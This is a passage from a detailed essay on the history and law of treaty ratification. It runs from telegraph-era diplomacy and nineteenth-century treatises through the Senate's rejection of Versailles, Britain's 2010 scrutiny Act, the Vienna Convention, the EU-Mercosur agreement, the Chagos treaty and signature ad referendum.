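The tsar had already accepted the terms by cable, so his ratification was almost a formality. The cable made much less difference on the American side. Seward was in Washington and needed no cable to consult the President, but neither of them could promise the Senate's consent. Even when the telegraph let a government review terms before its envoy signed them, the envoy could not know how a legislature would vote.

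Some people expected the telegraph to make resident envoys unnecessary. They argued, according to Foster's *The Practice of Diplomacy* (1906), that with steamships, telegrams and newspapers, foreign ministries could write to each other directly, consuls could look after citizens abroad, and governments could send special missions when something important came up. Foster, a former American secretary of state, disagreed. He quoted one of his predecessors, Frederick Frelinghuysen, who had told Congress in the 1880s that a government "can only outline the policy" and must leave its agent to achieve it. Frelinghuysen thought an envoy was still needed to report on the other government's mood and to conduct the talks in person.

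Doubts about the need for diplomats abroad were older than the telegraph. John Adams, who had just helped to negotiate American independence, suggested in 1783 that the country might soon recall all its ministers from Europe. In evidence that Foster also quotes, the British politician Richard Cobden asked Lord Palmerston whether newspapers and better postal services had made ambassadors less important, and Palmerston answered that ambassadors had become more important. Foster calls Palmerston prime minister at the time, but Foster's source dates from the early 1850s, before Palmerston held that office, so the exchange is of little use as evidence about international telegraphy.

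Frelinghuysen and Foster were also defending a diplomatic service that members of Congress wanted to cut, and neither was discussing ratification in these passages. But they identify a limit of the telegraph. An envoy who receives new orders every day may still misjudge the other side, choose a careless phrase or give way too early. His government therefore has a reason to review the finished text, even if he can quickly consult it by telegraph during the negotiations.

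A negotiator may also ignore his orders. In 1879 the Chinese envoy Chonghou went to Russia to recover the Ili region in Central Asia, which Russian troops had occupied. He accepted terms that let Russia keep an important part of it. Although the telegraph did not yet reach Beijing and messages had to travel the rest of the way by other means, the Chinese government learned of the terms in time to tell him not to sign. He replied that the text was already settled and signed it at Livadia on 2 October.

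China refused to ratify. The court sentenced Chonghou to death but later released him after foreign governments appealed on his behalf. A new envoy negotiated another treaty, signed in February 1881, under which China recovered most of the disputed land and paid Russia nine million roubles instead of five. China had no parliament, and its government complained, as Ferdinand and Isabella had in 1503, that its envoy had disobeyed. Faster communications had let the government object before the signature, but it still needed the power to refuse ratification to stop the treaty from taking effect.

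The telegraph probably reduced the need for ratification in routine business. By 1890 the English jurist William Edward Hall accepted that states often made binding agreements by exchanging diplomatic notes. In his view, unless custom required express ratification, a state accepted an obligation its foreign minister had taken on this way if it did not repudiate it as soon as the proper authority found out. Such a rule is more practical when the authority can find out quickly, as the telegraph allowed.

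Szymański explains the growth of simpler agreements differently, arguing that governments wanted to escape the strict requirements of ratification. In the United States this led to executive agreements, which a president makes without submitting a treaty to the Senate for consent. Both explanations are plausible but hard to separate, because a government that wanted to avoid a slow vote at home could also use the telegraph to supervise the talks. Neither implies that governments gave up the right to refuse treaties that they still made subject to ratification.

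The telegraph may have reinforced the shift toward treating ratification as a judgment on the treaty itself, but did not start it. The Dutch and French refusals of 1841 and 1842 came before international telegraph lines. Once a government could read and approve every clause by telegraph before signature, it could no longer plausibly blame its envoy if it refused to ratify. It had to give another reason, such as a hostile legislature or a change in circumstances.

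### When the textbooks allowed refusal

Lawyers were slower than governments to accept that a state could refuse to ratify a treaty for reasons of its own. Henry Wheaton, an American diplomat, published one of the most widely used treatises on international law in 1836. He preferred Bynkershoek's account to Grotius and Pufendorf's, so he still thought that a sovereign had a duty to ratify if his envoy had obeyed orders. The 1855 edition, published seven years after Wheaton's death, kept this passage.

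Wheaton allowed several exceptions. A sovereign could refuse to ratify if the envoy had exceeded his authority, if the treaty had become impossible to perform or would injure a third party's rights, if both sides had made a mistake about an important fact, or if the circumstances on which the treaty depended had changed. Wheaton thought most of these grounds would release a state even after ratification, so it made sense to let the state rely on them earlier. None of them allowed a government to refuse because it had come to dislike the bargain.

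Wheaton treated legislatures separately. He held that where a constitution required the consent of a senate or parliament, every negotiation with that country took place on the understanding that the legislature might refuse. Later, as American minister in Berlin, he signed a commercial treaty with the Zollverein in March 1844. A Senate committee objected that Congress should set import duties by legislation, and the Senate let the treaty lapse.

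August Wilhelm Heffter, a Prussian jurist whose treatise first appeared in 1844, also accepted that states had to ratify treaties made by their envoys. According to Hall, he thought a state had a moral duty to ratify if its envoy had kept within his full powers. This was weaker than the older doctrine, because a state could break a moral duty without breaking the law. But in his view, another government could still fairly reproach a state that refused without a good reason.

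Phillimore, whose treatise began to appear in 1854, was more conservative. Hall still cited him in 1890 as supporting the view that an envoy with full powers binds his state. Phillimore relied on the German jurist Johann Ludwig Klüber, who held that a treaty signed by such an envoy was valid without ratification unless the full powers or the treaty had reserved it. By Klüber's time governments usually did reserve it, so the disagreement between Phillimore and Heffter affected fewer treaties than their words suggest. It did affect the meaning of the reservation. For Klüber, a phrase such as "subject to ratification" was what prevented a signature from binding the state.

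Hall, whose treatise first appeared in 1880, moved furthest from the old rule. In the 1890 edition he wrote that the likeness between a private agent and an envoy was little more than nominal. He argued that a treaty could affect the complex and vital interests of a whole country, and that no government could risk letting one man's mistake or negligence damage them. He thought that in strict law a state could perhaps always refuse to ratify, but he said with less hesitation that morally it should not refuse without solid reasons.

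Hall first listed reasons for refusing ratification that were close to Wheaton's. A state might refuse if its envoy had exceeded his instructions, the treaty conflicted with earlier obligations or a party's constitution, circumstances had suddenly changed, or there had been a mistake about the facts. He then considered Guizot's broader claim that important new facts between signature and ratification gave a state a full right to refuse. Hall decided that this came closer to what states needed than any list, because relations between modern states were so complicated that the next good reason for refusing would probably be one nobody had thought of.

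This left each state free to decide whether to ratify, restrained by its sense of honour and the harm it might suffer if it refused without cause. Hall still wanted to protect states from their envoys' errors, although cables already connected most of the world's capitals when he was writing. He also thought that treaties had become too important and too varied to be covered by a fixed set of excuses for refusal. Neither reason depended on parliaments or slow communications.

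Hall treated parliaments separately. A body such as the Senate might never have seen the envoy's instructions. It had an absolute right to reject a treaty, and even the moral limits on other refusals did not apply to it. Hall justified this by a rule that Grotius would have recognised, that a state's agents bind it only within their authority. An executive that needed a legislature's consent had no authority to promise that consent, and the other side had a duty to take reasonable care to find this out. Hall had rejected the old comparison with a private agent as a reason for making states ratify, but he used it to help explain why legislatures could refuse.

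Traces of the older doctrine remained. Hall agreed that a treaty normally came into operation only when ratifications were exchanged, but he dated certain effects from the signature, including the change of nationality in ceded territory. Ratification in private law similarly takes effect from the date of the agent's act. States could agree on a different date, as in the 1856 peace of Paris, which took effect from ratification.

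Hall died in 1894, but other lawyers kept his treatise in print, and *The Obligation to Ratify Treaties* cited its seventh edition in 1919. Hall had also rejected the argument that Adams and Guizot had based on words in the full powers reserving ratification. By 1890 governments routinely put such a reservation in the full powers or in the treaty, but Hall thought it had no legal value because a state could refuse ratification without it.

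## Free refusal as settled law, from Versailles to the present

Twenty-five years after Hall's death, the United States refused a treaty that its own President had negotiated and signed.

### The Senate and the Treaty of Versailles

Woodrow Wilson went to Paris in December 1918 to negotiate the peace with Germany in person. He took no senators with him, which offended a Senate that the Republicans had just won, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. He signed the treaty on 28 June 1919. Nobody could use the traditional excuse for refusing ratification, that an envoy had disobeyed his orders, because the President had acted for himself.

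Much of the opposition concerned Article 10 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, in which members promised to protect one another's territory. Roads to the Great War (2023) recounts that opponents argued it gave the League's Council the American government's power to go to war. Some senators, known as the Irreconcilables, rejected the League on any terms. Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led a larger group that would accept it with changes, and in November they attached 14 reservations. One denied any duty to defend another member unless Congress agreed. Ratification would take effect only after at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan had accepted the reservations in writing.

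The Senate voted on this version on 19 November 1919. Wilson had urged Democratic senators to oppose any treaty with reservations, according to Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?*, and they joined the Irreconcilables to defeat it by 55 votes to 39. The Senate then took up the treaty as Wilson had signed it. Lodge's Republicans now voted with the Irreconcilables, and it lost by 53 votes to 38. On 19 March 1920 the version with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35, but as findingDulcinea notes, it was seven votes short of two-thirds. (The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center prints that last result the wrong way round, as 35–49.)

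Most senators had voted for the treaty in one form or the other. But while the Senate can attach a reservation by a simple majority, as Ballotpedia's *Advice and Consent* explains, it needs two-thirds to approve the resulting treaty. Lodge therefore had enough votes to change the treaty but not to pass it, and Wilson's supporters could block Lodge's version but not pass their own.

The other signatories could go ahead without the United States because the treaty needed ratifications only from Germany and three of the main Allied powers. It entered into force on 10 January 1920 among the states that had ratified it. The United States made a separate treaty with Germany in August 1921.

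France lost the most. On the day Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles, he also signed a promise to help France if Germany attacked it without provocation. Britain made a parallel promise, which would take effect only when the United States ratified the American one. France had softened its demands on the Rhineland to get these guarantees, but it lost both because the Senate never voted on the American promise. The French had good reason to feel cheated, but they had known from the start that the Senate would have to consent.

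Sir Edward Grey, who as foreign secretary had failed to get the Declaration of London ratified, explained why the Senate's refusal of the Treaty of Versailles was lawful. In January 1920, after spending the autumn of 1919 in Washington as a special ambassador, he wrote to The Times that nobody could accuse the United States of bad faith, because its Constitution made the Senate an independent part of the treaty-making power. Grey was giving his own view, and he had reason to be tactful because he hoped the Senate would still approve the treaty. Even so, his view was far from that of Palmerston, who told the Commons in 1842 that no domestic difficulty could excuse a refusal.

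The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* ranks the refusal fifth among the worst decisions in American foreign policy. The ranking concerns the refusal's consequences, so Grey could have agreed with it without changing his mind about the law.

### Treaties the Senate never votes on

By 1999 the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. That is about one rejection for every 74 treaties that it decided. In December 2012 it fell five votes short of approving the United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people.

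The Senate can also do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can hold it without acting. Unlike an ordinary bill, which dies when a Congress ends, a treaty stays pending until the Senate decides on it or the President withdraws it, according to ProQuest's *Senate Treaty Documents*. In November 2006, the first entry in the U.S. Senate's *Treaties*, a list of pending treaties, was a labour convention on freedom of association dated August 1949. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and President Nixon submitted it to the Senate the next year, but the Senate has still not consented to it.

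The official count of 21 Senate rejections leaves out treaties that never reached a vote, and arms control treaties suggest how large that omission is. The United States signed about 20 arms control agreements over 60 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*. The Senate voted down only one, but on three other occasions it did not vote on treaties that it would probably have rejected. The same ratio may not hold for tax or extradition treaties, which arouse less opposition, but a government judging its chances with the Senate should still count the treaties that never reached a vote.

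A president who expects to lose the Senate vote may also decide not to join a treaty. *An Empirical Look at US Treaty Practice* (2014) finds that the United States joined 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s but only 62 in the following decade. It notes that the fall probably has many causes, so the Senate's reluctance explains at most part of it.

### Britain's power of delay

The British Parliament gained a regular chance to examine treaties in 1924. Arthur Ponsonby, a junior foreign minister in the first Labour government, was asking the Commons to pass the bill to implement the Treaty of Lausanne, the peace with Turkey. The Spectator (1924) reported that he used the occasion to announce that the government would now lay every signed treaty before Parliament for 21 days before ratifying it.

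Ponsonby did not promise a vote, because he thought that approving every treaty by resolution would waste Parliament's time and that ministers could treat the absence of objections as consent. The next government dropped his rule, but Labour restored it in 1929 and later governments kept it. The Hansard Society's *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications* calls this a negative procedure, because the government can ratify a treaty unless Parliament objects. In the United States, by contrast, the President cannot ratify a treaty if the Senate stays silent.

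The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* turned the practice into law and gave Parliament's objections legal effect. A minister must publish the treaty and lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days (days on which both Houses sit). If neither House resolves against ratification in that time, the government may ratify. The minister can extend the period by up to 21 sitting days at a time.

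If only the House of Lords objects, the government may ratify as soon as a minister lays a statement giving reasons for going ahead. If the House of Commons objects, the minister's statement starts another period of 21 sitting days, and the government may ratify only if the Commons does not object again. The Commons can object any number of times, so it could in theory delay a treaty indefinitely, though it cannot amend one.

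Ministers can avoid this procedure in exceptional cases. They must tell Parliament why, before ratification or as soon as practicable afterwards, and they lose this option once either House has resolved against the treaty. The Act also exempts some kinds of treaty, including double-taxation agreements.

The Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* reports that the Commons has never used its power to delay ratification. To use it, members need time for a debate, and the government controls most of the timetable. In January 2024 the Lords advised the government to delay ratifying a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda. ConservativeHome's *Parliament should play a more active role* (2024) reports critics' complaints that ministers had given the Commons no time to debate it. The government replied that members had already discussed the plan when they debated a related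 bill, and it ratified the treaty that April.

A House of Lords committee concluded in September 2025 that the 2010 Act was a "weak and insufficient mechanism", as Wired-Gov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025) reports. When the Lords debated the committee's findings in March 2026, one speaker called the Commons' power to delay "more theoretical than real", according to Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster*.

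Members of these bodies stand to gain from a larger role for Parliament, but nobody seems to dispute their main finding that the Commons has never voted to stop a treaty under the Act. Parliament has more influence when a treaty requires a change in the law, as it did with the Declaration of London in 1911. The government must then win votes in both Houses and cannot just wait for 21 days to pass.

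### If the text is silent

The negotiators usually decide whether a particular treaty needs ratification and write that into the text, a question none of these procedures settles. If the negotiators forget, one side may think its signature was final while the other is still waiting for its parliament.

In 1929 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court, held that conventions bind a state only through ratification, apart from certain exceptional cases. Poland had signed a convention on navigable waterways at Barcelona in 1921 but had not ratified it. Six other states argued that the convention still governed Poland's stretches of the Oder river system because Poland had ratified the Treaty of Versailles, which referred to a future convention of this kind. The court rejected their argument.

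The International Law Commission took much longer to decide. Lauterpacht's presumption in favour of ratification protected a state from a commitment its legislature had never seen, while Fitzmaurice's presumption in favour of signature protected a state that had relied on the other party's signature and could not have known that a second decision would follow.

In 1962 the Commission sided with Lauterpacht and drafted a rule that treaties in principle require ratification. It then had to add exceptions for the agreements that governments routinely made without ratification, such as exchanges of diplomatic notes. By 1966 it had dropped the rule because the exceptions left the rule with little effect. Some delegations at the Vienna conference of 1968–69 tried to restore a presumption for or against requiring ratification, but failed.

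The Vienna Convention sets no default for how a state consents to a treaty. Article 11 lists the possible ways, including signature, an exchange of instruments, ratification and accession, and allows any other means the parties agree on. Under Article 14, whether a treaty needs ratification depends on what the states intended, and Article 12 sets out similar tests for whether signature alone binds them.

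Suppose that Maren and Tolva forget to put a ratification clause in their fishing treaty. If Maren's envoy showed full powers containing the words "subject to ratification", Maren can still decide whether to ratify. If ratification came up in neither the envoys' papers nor the talks, no article covers the case, and a court would have to infer what the two governments intended from the form of the document and their later behaviour. If Maren's coastguard let Tolva's boats into the bay the morning after the signing, the signatures were probably enough to bind both states.

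International courts have treated ratification as essential when a treaty requires it. In the 1952 Ambatielos case between Greece and Britain, the International Court of Justice called ratification "not, therefore, a mere formality, but an act of vital importance".

In 1969 the Court went further in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf. West Germany had signed the relevant convention in 1958 and announced that it meant to ratify, but it never did. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had accepted the convention's method of drawing boundaries through its conduct and public statements. The Court held that the convention did not bind Germany, reasoning that when a treaty lays down how a state is to join, a court should not lightly assume that the state has joined in some other way. Under Wicquefort's rule, West Germany would have had to ratify once its envoy signed, but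 by 1969 even announcing that it would ratify did not commit it to do so.

### Conduct between signature and ratification

Under Article 18, a state must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose between signature and ratification. This rule keeps a small part of the older idea that a signature commits the signer's government.

The Treaty of Lausanne, the subject of Ponsonby's bill, produced an early example of a breach. Turkey signed it in July 1923 and, before it entered into force, seized property belonging to a Greek national named Megalidis. The treaty protected such property, but seized property might be gone by the time that protection began. In 1928 a joint Greek and Turkish arbitral tribunal held that Turkey had a duty, from the date of signature, to do nothing that would impair the treaty's operation.

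The European Union's handling of its trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, is an example of permitted conduct. The two sides signed the agreement on 17 January 2026, and European customs officers kept collecting the old duties until 1 May. Exporters received none of the treaty's benefits in that period, but the delay did not put those benefits out of reach, because the EU could still lower its duties when the agreement took effect.

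Many cases are less clear. Lawyers disagree about whether an act breaches the obligation only if it makes the treaty pointless, or whether undermining one of the treaty's main aims is enough. They also disagree about whether a breach requires bad faith. The International Law Commission proposed extending the obligation to states that were still negotiating, but the Vienna conference removed that part.

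The United States ended an interim obligation in May 2002 by informing the United Nations that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute President Clinton's government had signed in 2000. Its letter to the Secretary-General was three sentences long and gave no reasons.

### Agreements that bind on signature

A government that wants to avoid a separate decision on ratification can exchange notes or sign a text that enters into force on signature. Since the Second World War, more than nine in ten of the United States' binding international agreements have been executive agreements, which presidents make without the Senate's two-thirds vote. Many rest on an earlier statute or treaty, so Congress has sometimes still had a say.

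In Britain the choice of form also determines whether the 2010 Act applies. The Act defines ratification as the deposit or delivery of certain documents, such as an instrument of ratification or a notice that domestic procedures are complete, and does not include signature. A treaty that binds Britain when a minister signs it therefore never triggers the period of 21 sitting days, however important it is.

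Governments can avoid the Act in another way by making an arrangement that is not legally binding, often called a "memorandum of understanding". The British government first arranged to send asylum seekers to Rwanda through such a memorandum in 2022, and only later made a treaty. After Britain left the European Union, its trade department proposed using memoranda until new trade agreements were ready, according to Prospect's *Treaties matter but parliament is barely given a say*. A memorandum leaves each government legally free to change its mind, so it gives the other side less assurance than a treaty would.

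The name does not settle the matter, though, as Somalia learned after signing a memorandum of understanding with Kenya. The two countries disagreed about their boundary in the Indian Ocean. Each also wanted to claim seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its coast, and the United Nations commission that examines such claims will not normally consider a disputed area if a neighbour objects. In Nairobi on 7 April 2009, they agreed not to object to each other's claims. Kenya's foreign minister and Somalia's planning minister signed the document, and its last paragraph brought it into force on signature.

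Somalia's transitional parliament rejected the memorandum that August. In October the prime minister told the United Nations about the vote and asked it to treat the document as having no effect.

In 2014 Somalia asked the International Court of Justice to draw the boundary. Kenya replied that the Court had no jurisdiction, because the two states had agreed in the memorandum to settle the boundary by negotiation once the commission had finished its work. The judges therefore had to decide whether the memorandum bound Somalia.

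Somalia argued that its minister lacked authority to bind the state and that its interim constitution required parliament to ratify the agreement. The Court rejected both arguments on 2 February 2017. The prime minister had given the minister full powers to sign. The text provided for entry into force on signature and did not mention ratification. The judges also found no reason to think Kenya knew that the minister's signature might be insufficient under Somali law. Kenya had registered the memorandum with the United Nations as a treaty, and Somalia took almost five years to protest.

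Hall thought a state must take reasonable care to find out whether its partner needed a legislature's consent. The Court rejected a general duty of this kind in 2002, when Nigeria claimed that a declaration its head of state had signed with Cameroon's president was invalid because Nigeria's Supreme Military Council had not approved it. The Court later applied the same principle to Somalia. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state that broke its own law in making a treaty can escape the treaty on that ground only if the violation was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

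The ruling meant that Somalia had given its consent four months before its legislators debated and voted on whether to approve the treaty. One can object that the rule exposes a state to one person's mistake, as Martens had feared. But Somalia could have avoided this danger by adding two or three words requiring ratification to the text or to the minister's full powers. Kenya could not have protected itself against a requirement that neither document mentioned.

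The memorandum did Somalia little harm in the end. The Court decided that the paragraph on negotiations did not prevent the two states from going to court, so it took the case, and in 2021 it drew the boundary.

### The European Union and Mercosur

Negotiators for the European Union and Mercosur spent more than 25 years on a trade agreement and then divided it into two texts. The interim agreement covers trade and investment, which the EU can regulate without its member states. The wider partnership agreement adds political cooperation, and all 27 member states must ratify it, according to MercoPress' *El acuerdo UE-Mercosur, seis meses después* (2026). When the wider agreement enters into force, it will replace the interim one.

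The European Parliament must consent before the EU can conclude either agreement. On 21 January 2026, four days after the signing, it voted 334 to 324 to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the agreements were compatible with the EU's founding treaties. This postponed Parliament's final vote until the Court responded, but did not reject either agreement, according to Infobae's *Las exportaciones de la Unión Europea al Mercosur subieron un 9%* (2026).

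The EU began applying the interim agreement anyway on 1 May. The Council, which represents the member governments, had authorised this in January. States often apply a treaty provisionally while they complete their domestic procedures. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, a state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. The European Parliament can therefore still refuse, but by the time it votes, companies may have traded on the new terms for more than a year.

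Poland asked the Court to suspend this provisional application, arguing that the EU institutions had put selected economic interests ahead of the treaties and that cheap imports would harm farmers, public health and the environment. The Court's Vice-President refused on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application*, 2026). He did not decide whether the Council had acted lawfully. The Court will rule on that later, and its opinion for the European Parliament is a separate case.

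The interim agreement was still being applied provisionally in early December 2026. The joint council that oversees it first met on 3 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told reporters there that the referral did not limit the EU in any way and that he expected a ruling in 2027, according to la diaria's *Uruguay pidió “voluntad política” y “sentido de equilibrio”* (2026). According to MercoPress, the Court may take until early 2028. A tax lawyer it quotes says the legal uncertainty is preventing businesses from planning, which is hard to reconcile with Šefčovič's confidence.

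Šefčovič also cited a 27 per cent rise in Mercosur's exports to Europe since May as evidence that the agreement was working. But Brazil's exports to the EU grew by almost 29 per cent between May and October mostly because of goods such as crude oil and soya that already entered duty-free, according to Exame's *Acordo UE-Mercosul pode ser refúgio contra tarifas de Trump e China* (2026). Sales of the goods that had gained new tariff advantages, which are most at risk if the European Parliament rejects the agreement, rose by about 19 per cent.

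### Britain, Mauritius and the Chagos Islands

Britain signed a treaty with Mauritius on 22 May 2025 to settle their dispute over the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Britain had separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and expelled their inhabitants to make way for an American base on Diego Garcia. Under the treaty, Mauritius would have sovereignty over all the islands, and Britain and the United States would keep the base for 99 years.

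The treaty enters into force only after both governments have notified each other that their internal procedures are complete. Parliamentary scrutiny in Britain ended on 3 July 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). PoliticsHome reports that the government had refused to make time for a Commons debate, so the treaty passed this stage easily. But Britain also needed a new law to implement the treaty, and had not passed one when the United States changed its position.

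President Trump's government welcomed the treaty in 2025, but he condemned it early in 2026. allAfrica's *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* links the change to quarrels over Greenland and Britain's refusal to let American forces use Diego Garcia for attacks on Iran. In April Britain stopped work on the legislation because it could not agree with Washington on updated arrangements for the base, according to allAfrica's *Quand le droit se heurte à la puissance* (2026). Britain and the United States made the original arrangements in 1966 by an exchange of notes that took effect the same day, without ratification. On 23 September Wes Streeting, the British defence secretary, acknowledged that the treaty with Mauritius could not proceed without American support.

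Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, met his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, on 4 November, and they agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. On 27 November the Mauritian foreign minister said that without such a plan his government would have to choose another course, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026). Neither government has promised to complete ratification by the end of the year, and Britain had still not ratified in early December.

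Britain is waiting for an ally that did not sign the treaty but has troops on the islands and has raised objections. This reason would have seemed strange to the older writers, since Britain does not accuse its negotiators of disobedience and neither House of Parliament has voted the treaty down. Vattel might have asked whether the ally's objections were a strong enough reason, but Britain does not have to meet his test today.

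Ramgoolam has threatened legal action. A claim that Britain must ratify would probably fail, because the treaty's entry into force depends on each side's internal procedures. Mauritius has a better argument from a 2019 advisory opinion, in which the International Court of Justice found that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The opinion is not itself binding, but any duty the court identified existed before the 2025 treaty and does not depend on ratification.

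The interim obligation also still applies. *Chagos Islands Deal Review* (Santos, 2026) describes the treaty as "not legally dead", and Burnham has not told Mauritius that Britain will not become a party. Britain would very likely breach Article 18 if it transferred the islands to the United States, because it could then no longer give Mauritius what the treaty promises. Britain can keep governing the islands as before without breaching that article, although Mauritius says Britain has no right to be there.

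## Signature ad referendum

Britain and Mauritius agreed that their treaty on the Chagos Islands would not take effect until both governments had approved it. An envoy can also withhold only his own government's commitment by writing "ad referendum", roughly "for referring back", beside his signature. The signature then becomes a full one only if his government confirms it.

### Deputies who had to ask

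The phrase comes from assemblies whose members could not commit the bodies that had sent them. The best known was the States General of the Dutch Republic, where each of the seven provinces had one vote. War, peace and new alliances needed every province's agreement. When a proposal fell outside a deputy's instructions, he took it ad referendum, meaning he reported it to his province and waited for orders. The province often could not answer at once either, because towns might hold most of the votes in its own assembly, and the towns' deputies had to consult their councils. In Holland, the richest province, eighteen towns had a vote.

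The Swiss Diet worked in much the same way. The cantons sent envoys with instructions, and the envoys referred any question their instructions didn't cover back home. In 1848 a new constitution replaced the Diet with a parliament whose members voted without instructions. The Swiss kept the word "referendum", but use it for referring a law to the voters to decide.

Dutch and Swiss deputies normally referred a proposal before accepting it, whereas an envoy who signs ad referendum today refers a finished text after signing it. In both cases, those who would have to carry out the agreement can read its terms before it commits them.

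### The Triple Alliance of 1668

In 1667 Louis XIV of France invaded the Spanish Netherlands, and the Dutch did not want him as a neighbour. Sir William Temple, an English diplomat, came to The Hague in January 1668 to negotiate an alliance that would press France and Spain to make peace. Johan de Witt, the leading minister of Holland, favoured the alliance, but the States General was supposed to consult the provinces first.

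By Temple's account, the French ambassador was not worried by the talks because he expected the towns to take six weeks to approve the treaty. He could have lobbied them in that time, and a few unwilling towns might have delayed the whole Republic's approval. The Dutch deputies instead signed on 23 January, after about five days of negotiation, and consulted their provinces afterwards. Temple wrote that they would have answered with their heads if the provinces had disowned them. The provinces approved, and Sweden formally joined in the spring. Much of this story depends on Temple, who had reason to make his success look daring.

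Referral protected the provinces from an alliance that might draw them into a war and make them pay for it, but it also caused delay and a loss of secrecy. In February, within the six weeks that the ambassador had counted on, French troops overran Franche-Comté, another Spanish possession. The alliance did not prevent this, but the allies had signed it by the time Louis had to decide how much to demand. He made peace in May and gave Franche-Comté back. He had also made a secret bargain with the emperor about the rest of the Spanish inheritance, so the alliance was probably only one of his reasons.

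Another Dutch negotiation took much longer. Britain, France and Prussia signed the Treaty of Hanover in September 1725, but the Dutch did not join until the following August. James Madison used this delay as a warning in *The Federalist* in 1787, while arguing for a stronger American government. He wrote that a foreign minister could defeat a matter taken ad referendum by tampering with the provinces and cities.

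The deputies of 1668 signed in the hope that the provinces would approve, a practice diplomats call acting *sub spe rati*. The provinces kept their right to decide, and the deputies themselves bore the risk of a refusal. An envoy who writes "ad referendum" beside his name shows the other side that his government may refuse, so neither he nor his government breaks a promise if it does.

### What the Vienna Convention provides

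The Vienna Convention deals with signature ad referendum in Articles 10 and 12. Under Article 10, unless the states have agreed on another procedure, such a signature authenticates the text just as a full signature or initials would. The wording is then final, even if the envoy's government never confirms his signature.

Under Article 12, a signature expresses a state's consent to be bound if the treaty gives signatures that effect, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed on it, or if the state made that intention clear in its envoy's full powers or during the talks. A signature ad referendum counts as a full signature for these purposes once the state confirms it, so it then has only the effect that a full signature would have had.

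If Maren's envoy signs the fishing treaty ad referendum and the treaty binds on signature, Maren accepts the whole treaty by confirming the signature. If the treaty also requires ratification, confirmation only makes Maren a signatory, which must still decide whether to ratify. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice set out this sequence in a 1956 report for the International Law Commission. In his draft, a state could not ratify on the basis of a signature ad referendum until it had confirmed that signature.

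When the Commission finished its own draft in 1966, it explained that a state confirms the signature, not the treaty. Confirmation resembles the older idea of ratification, in which a ruler only verified what his envoy had authority to do, except that a government may refuse to confirm because it dislikes the terms, without accusing its envoy of anything. Fitzmaurice's report suggests why no duty to confirm arises. He regarded a full signature as the act of the state, but a signature ad referendum as in some sense the act of the individual negotiator. Grotius and Wicquefort had argued that a ruler must keep a promise he had made through his agent, but on Fitzmaurice's view a state whose negotiator signs ad referendum has not yet promised anything.

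If the signature is partly the envoy's own act, it is less obvious that he needs full powers to give it. Fitzmaurice's draft exempted him, but six years later the drafting committee's text in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 659th meeting* (1962) required full powers for a signature "whether in full or ad referendum". The Vienna Convention largely kept this requirement. It has no separate rule on full powers for signature ad referendum, but under Article 7 anyone who authenticates a text for a state needs them, unless the practice of the states concerned or other circumstances show that those states meant to do without them.

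### The date of a confirmed signature

Lawyers disagreed more about when a confirmed signature takes effect. Suppose the fishing treaty binds on signature. On 1 March Tolva's envoy signs it outright and Maren's signs it ad referendum, and on 1 June Maren confirms. Maren's signature might take effect from 1 March or from 1 June.

Fitzmaurice did not deal with this question in his articles on signature. He treated signature ad referendum and initialling as having broadly the same effect, and thought a government could complete either by later signing in full or by formally announcing that it regarded the earlier act as a signature. His successor, Waldock (1962), distinguished the two in *First Report on the Law of Treaties*, where he undertook to explain "the mysteries of signature ad referendum and initialling". He proposed that a signature ad referendum, once confirmed, should count as given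 on the day and at the place the envoy signed. Under his proposal, confirmation alone could not turn initials into a signature, and a state that initialled a text and signed it later would be a signatory only from the later date.

Waldock also wanted the government to confirm "within a reasonable time". The Commission had dropped this limit by 26 June 1962, when it adopted the article printed in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 668th meeting* (1962). The Commission kept his rule on the date as an absolute rule. Maren could therefore have waited years, and its confirmation would still have counted from 1 March.

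Governments commenting on the 1962 draft suggested that a state might prefer a later date. Waldock accepted the point and, in May 1965, offered a revised article under which confirmation would still count from the original signature "unless the State concerned specifies a later date". According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 783rd meeting* (1965), Herbert Briggs, the American member, saw no special advantage in making confirmation retroactive at all. He also doubted that signature ad referendum and initialling were important enough to need their own provisions.

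The original date has one advantage that Briggs did not mention. Waldock had noted in 1962 that treaties drawn up at large conferences often stayed open for signature for about six months, and that many governments preferred signing to joining later by accession. If Maren signed such a treaty ad referendum in the last week of that period and confirmed a month later, it would be a signatory only if the confirmation took effect from the date of the original signature. Otherwise it would have missed the deadline and would have to accede, if the treaty allowed it.

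The Commission rejected Waldock's amendment in 1966 because it would have let the confirming state choose its date with hindsight. Maren could see what happened between March and June before choosing. If its merchants had paid a lot of wine duty in those months, Maren would prefer 1 March and ask for the money back. If Tolva's boats would have caught a lot of fish in the bay, Maren would prefer 1 June. Tolva would have no such choice because it had signed outright.

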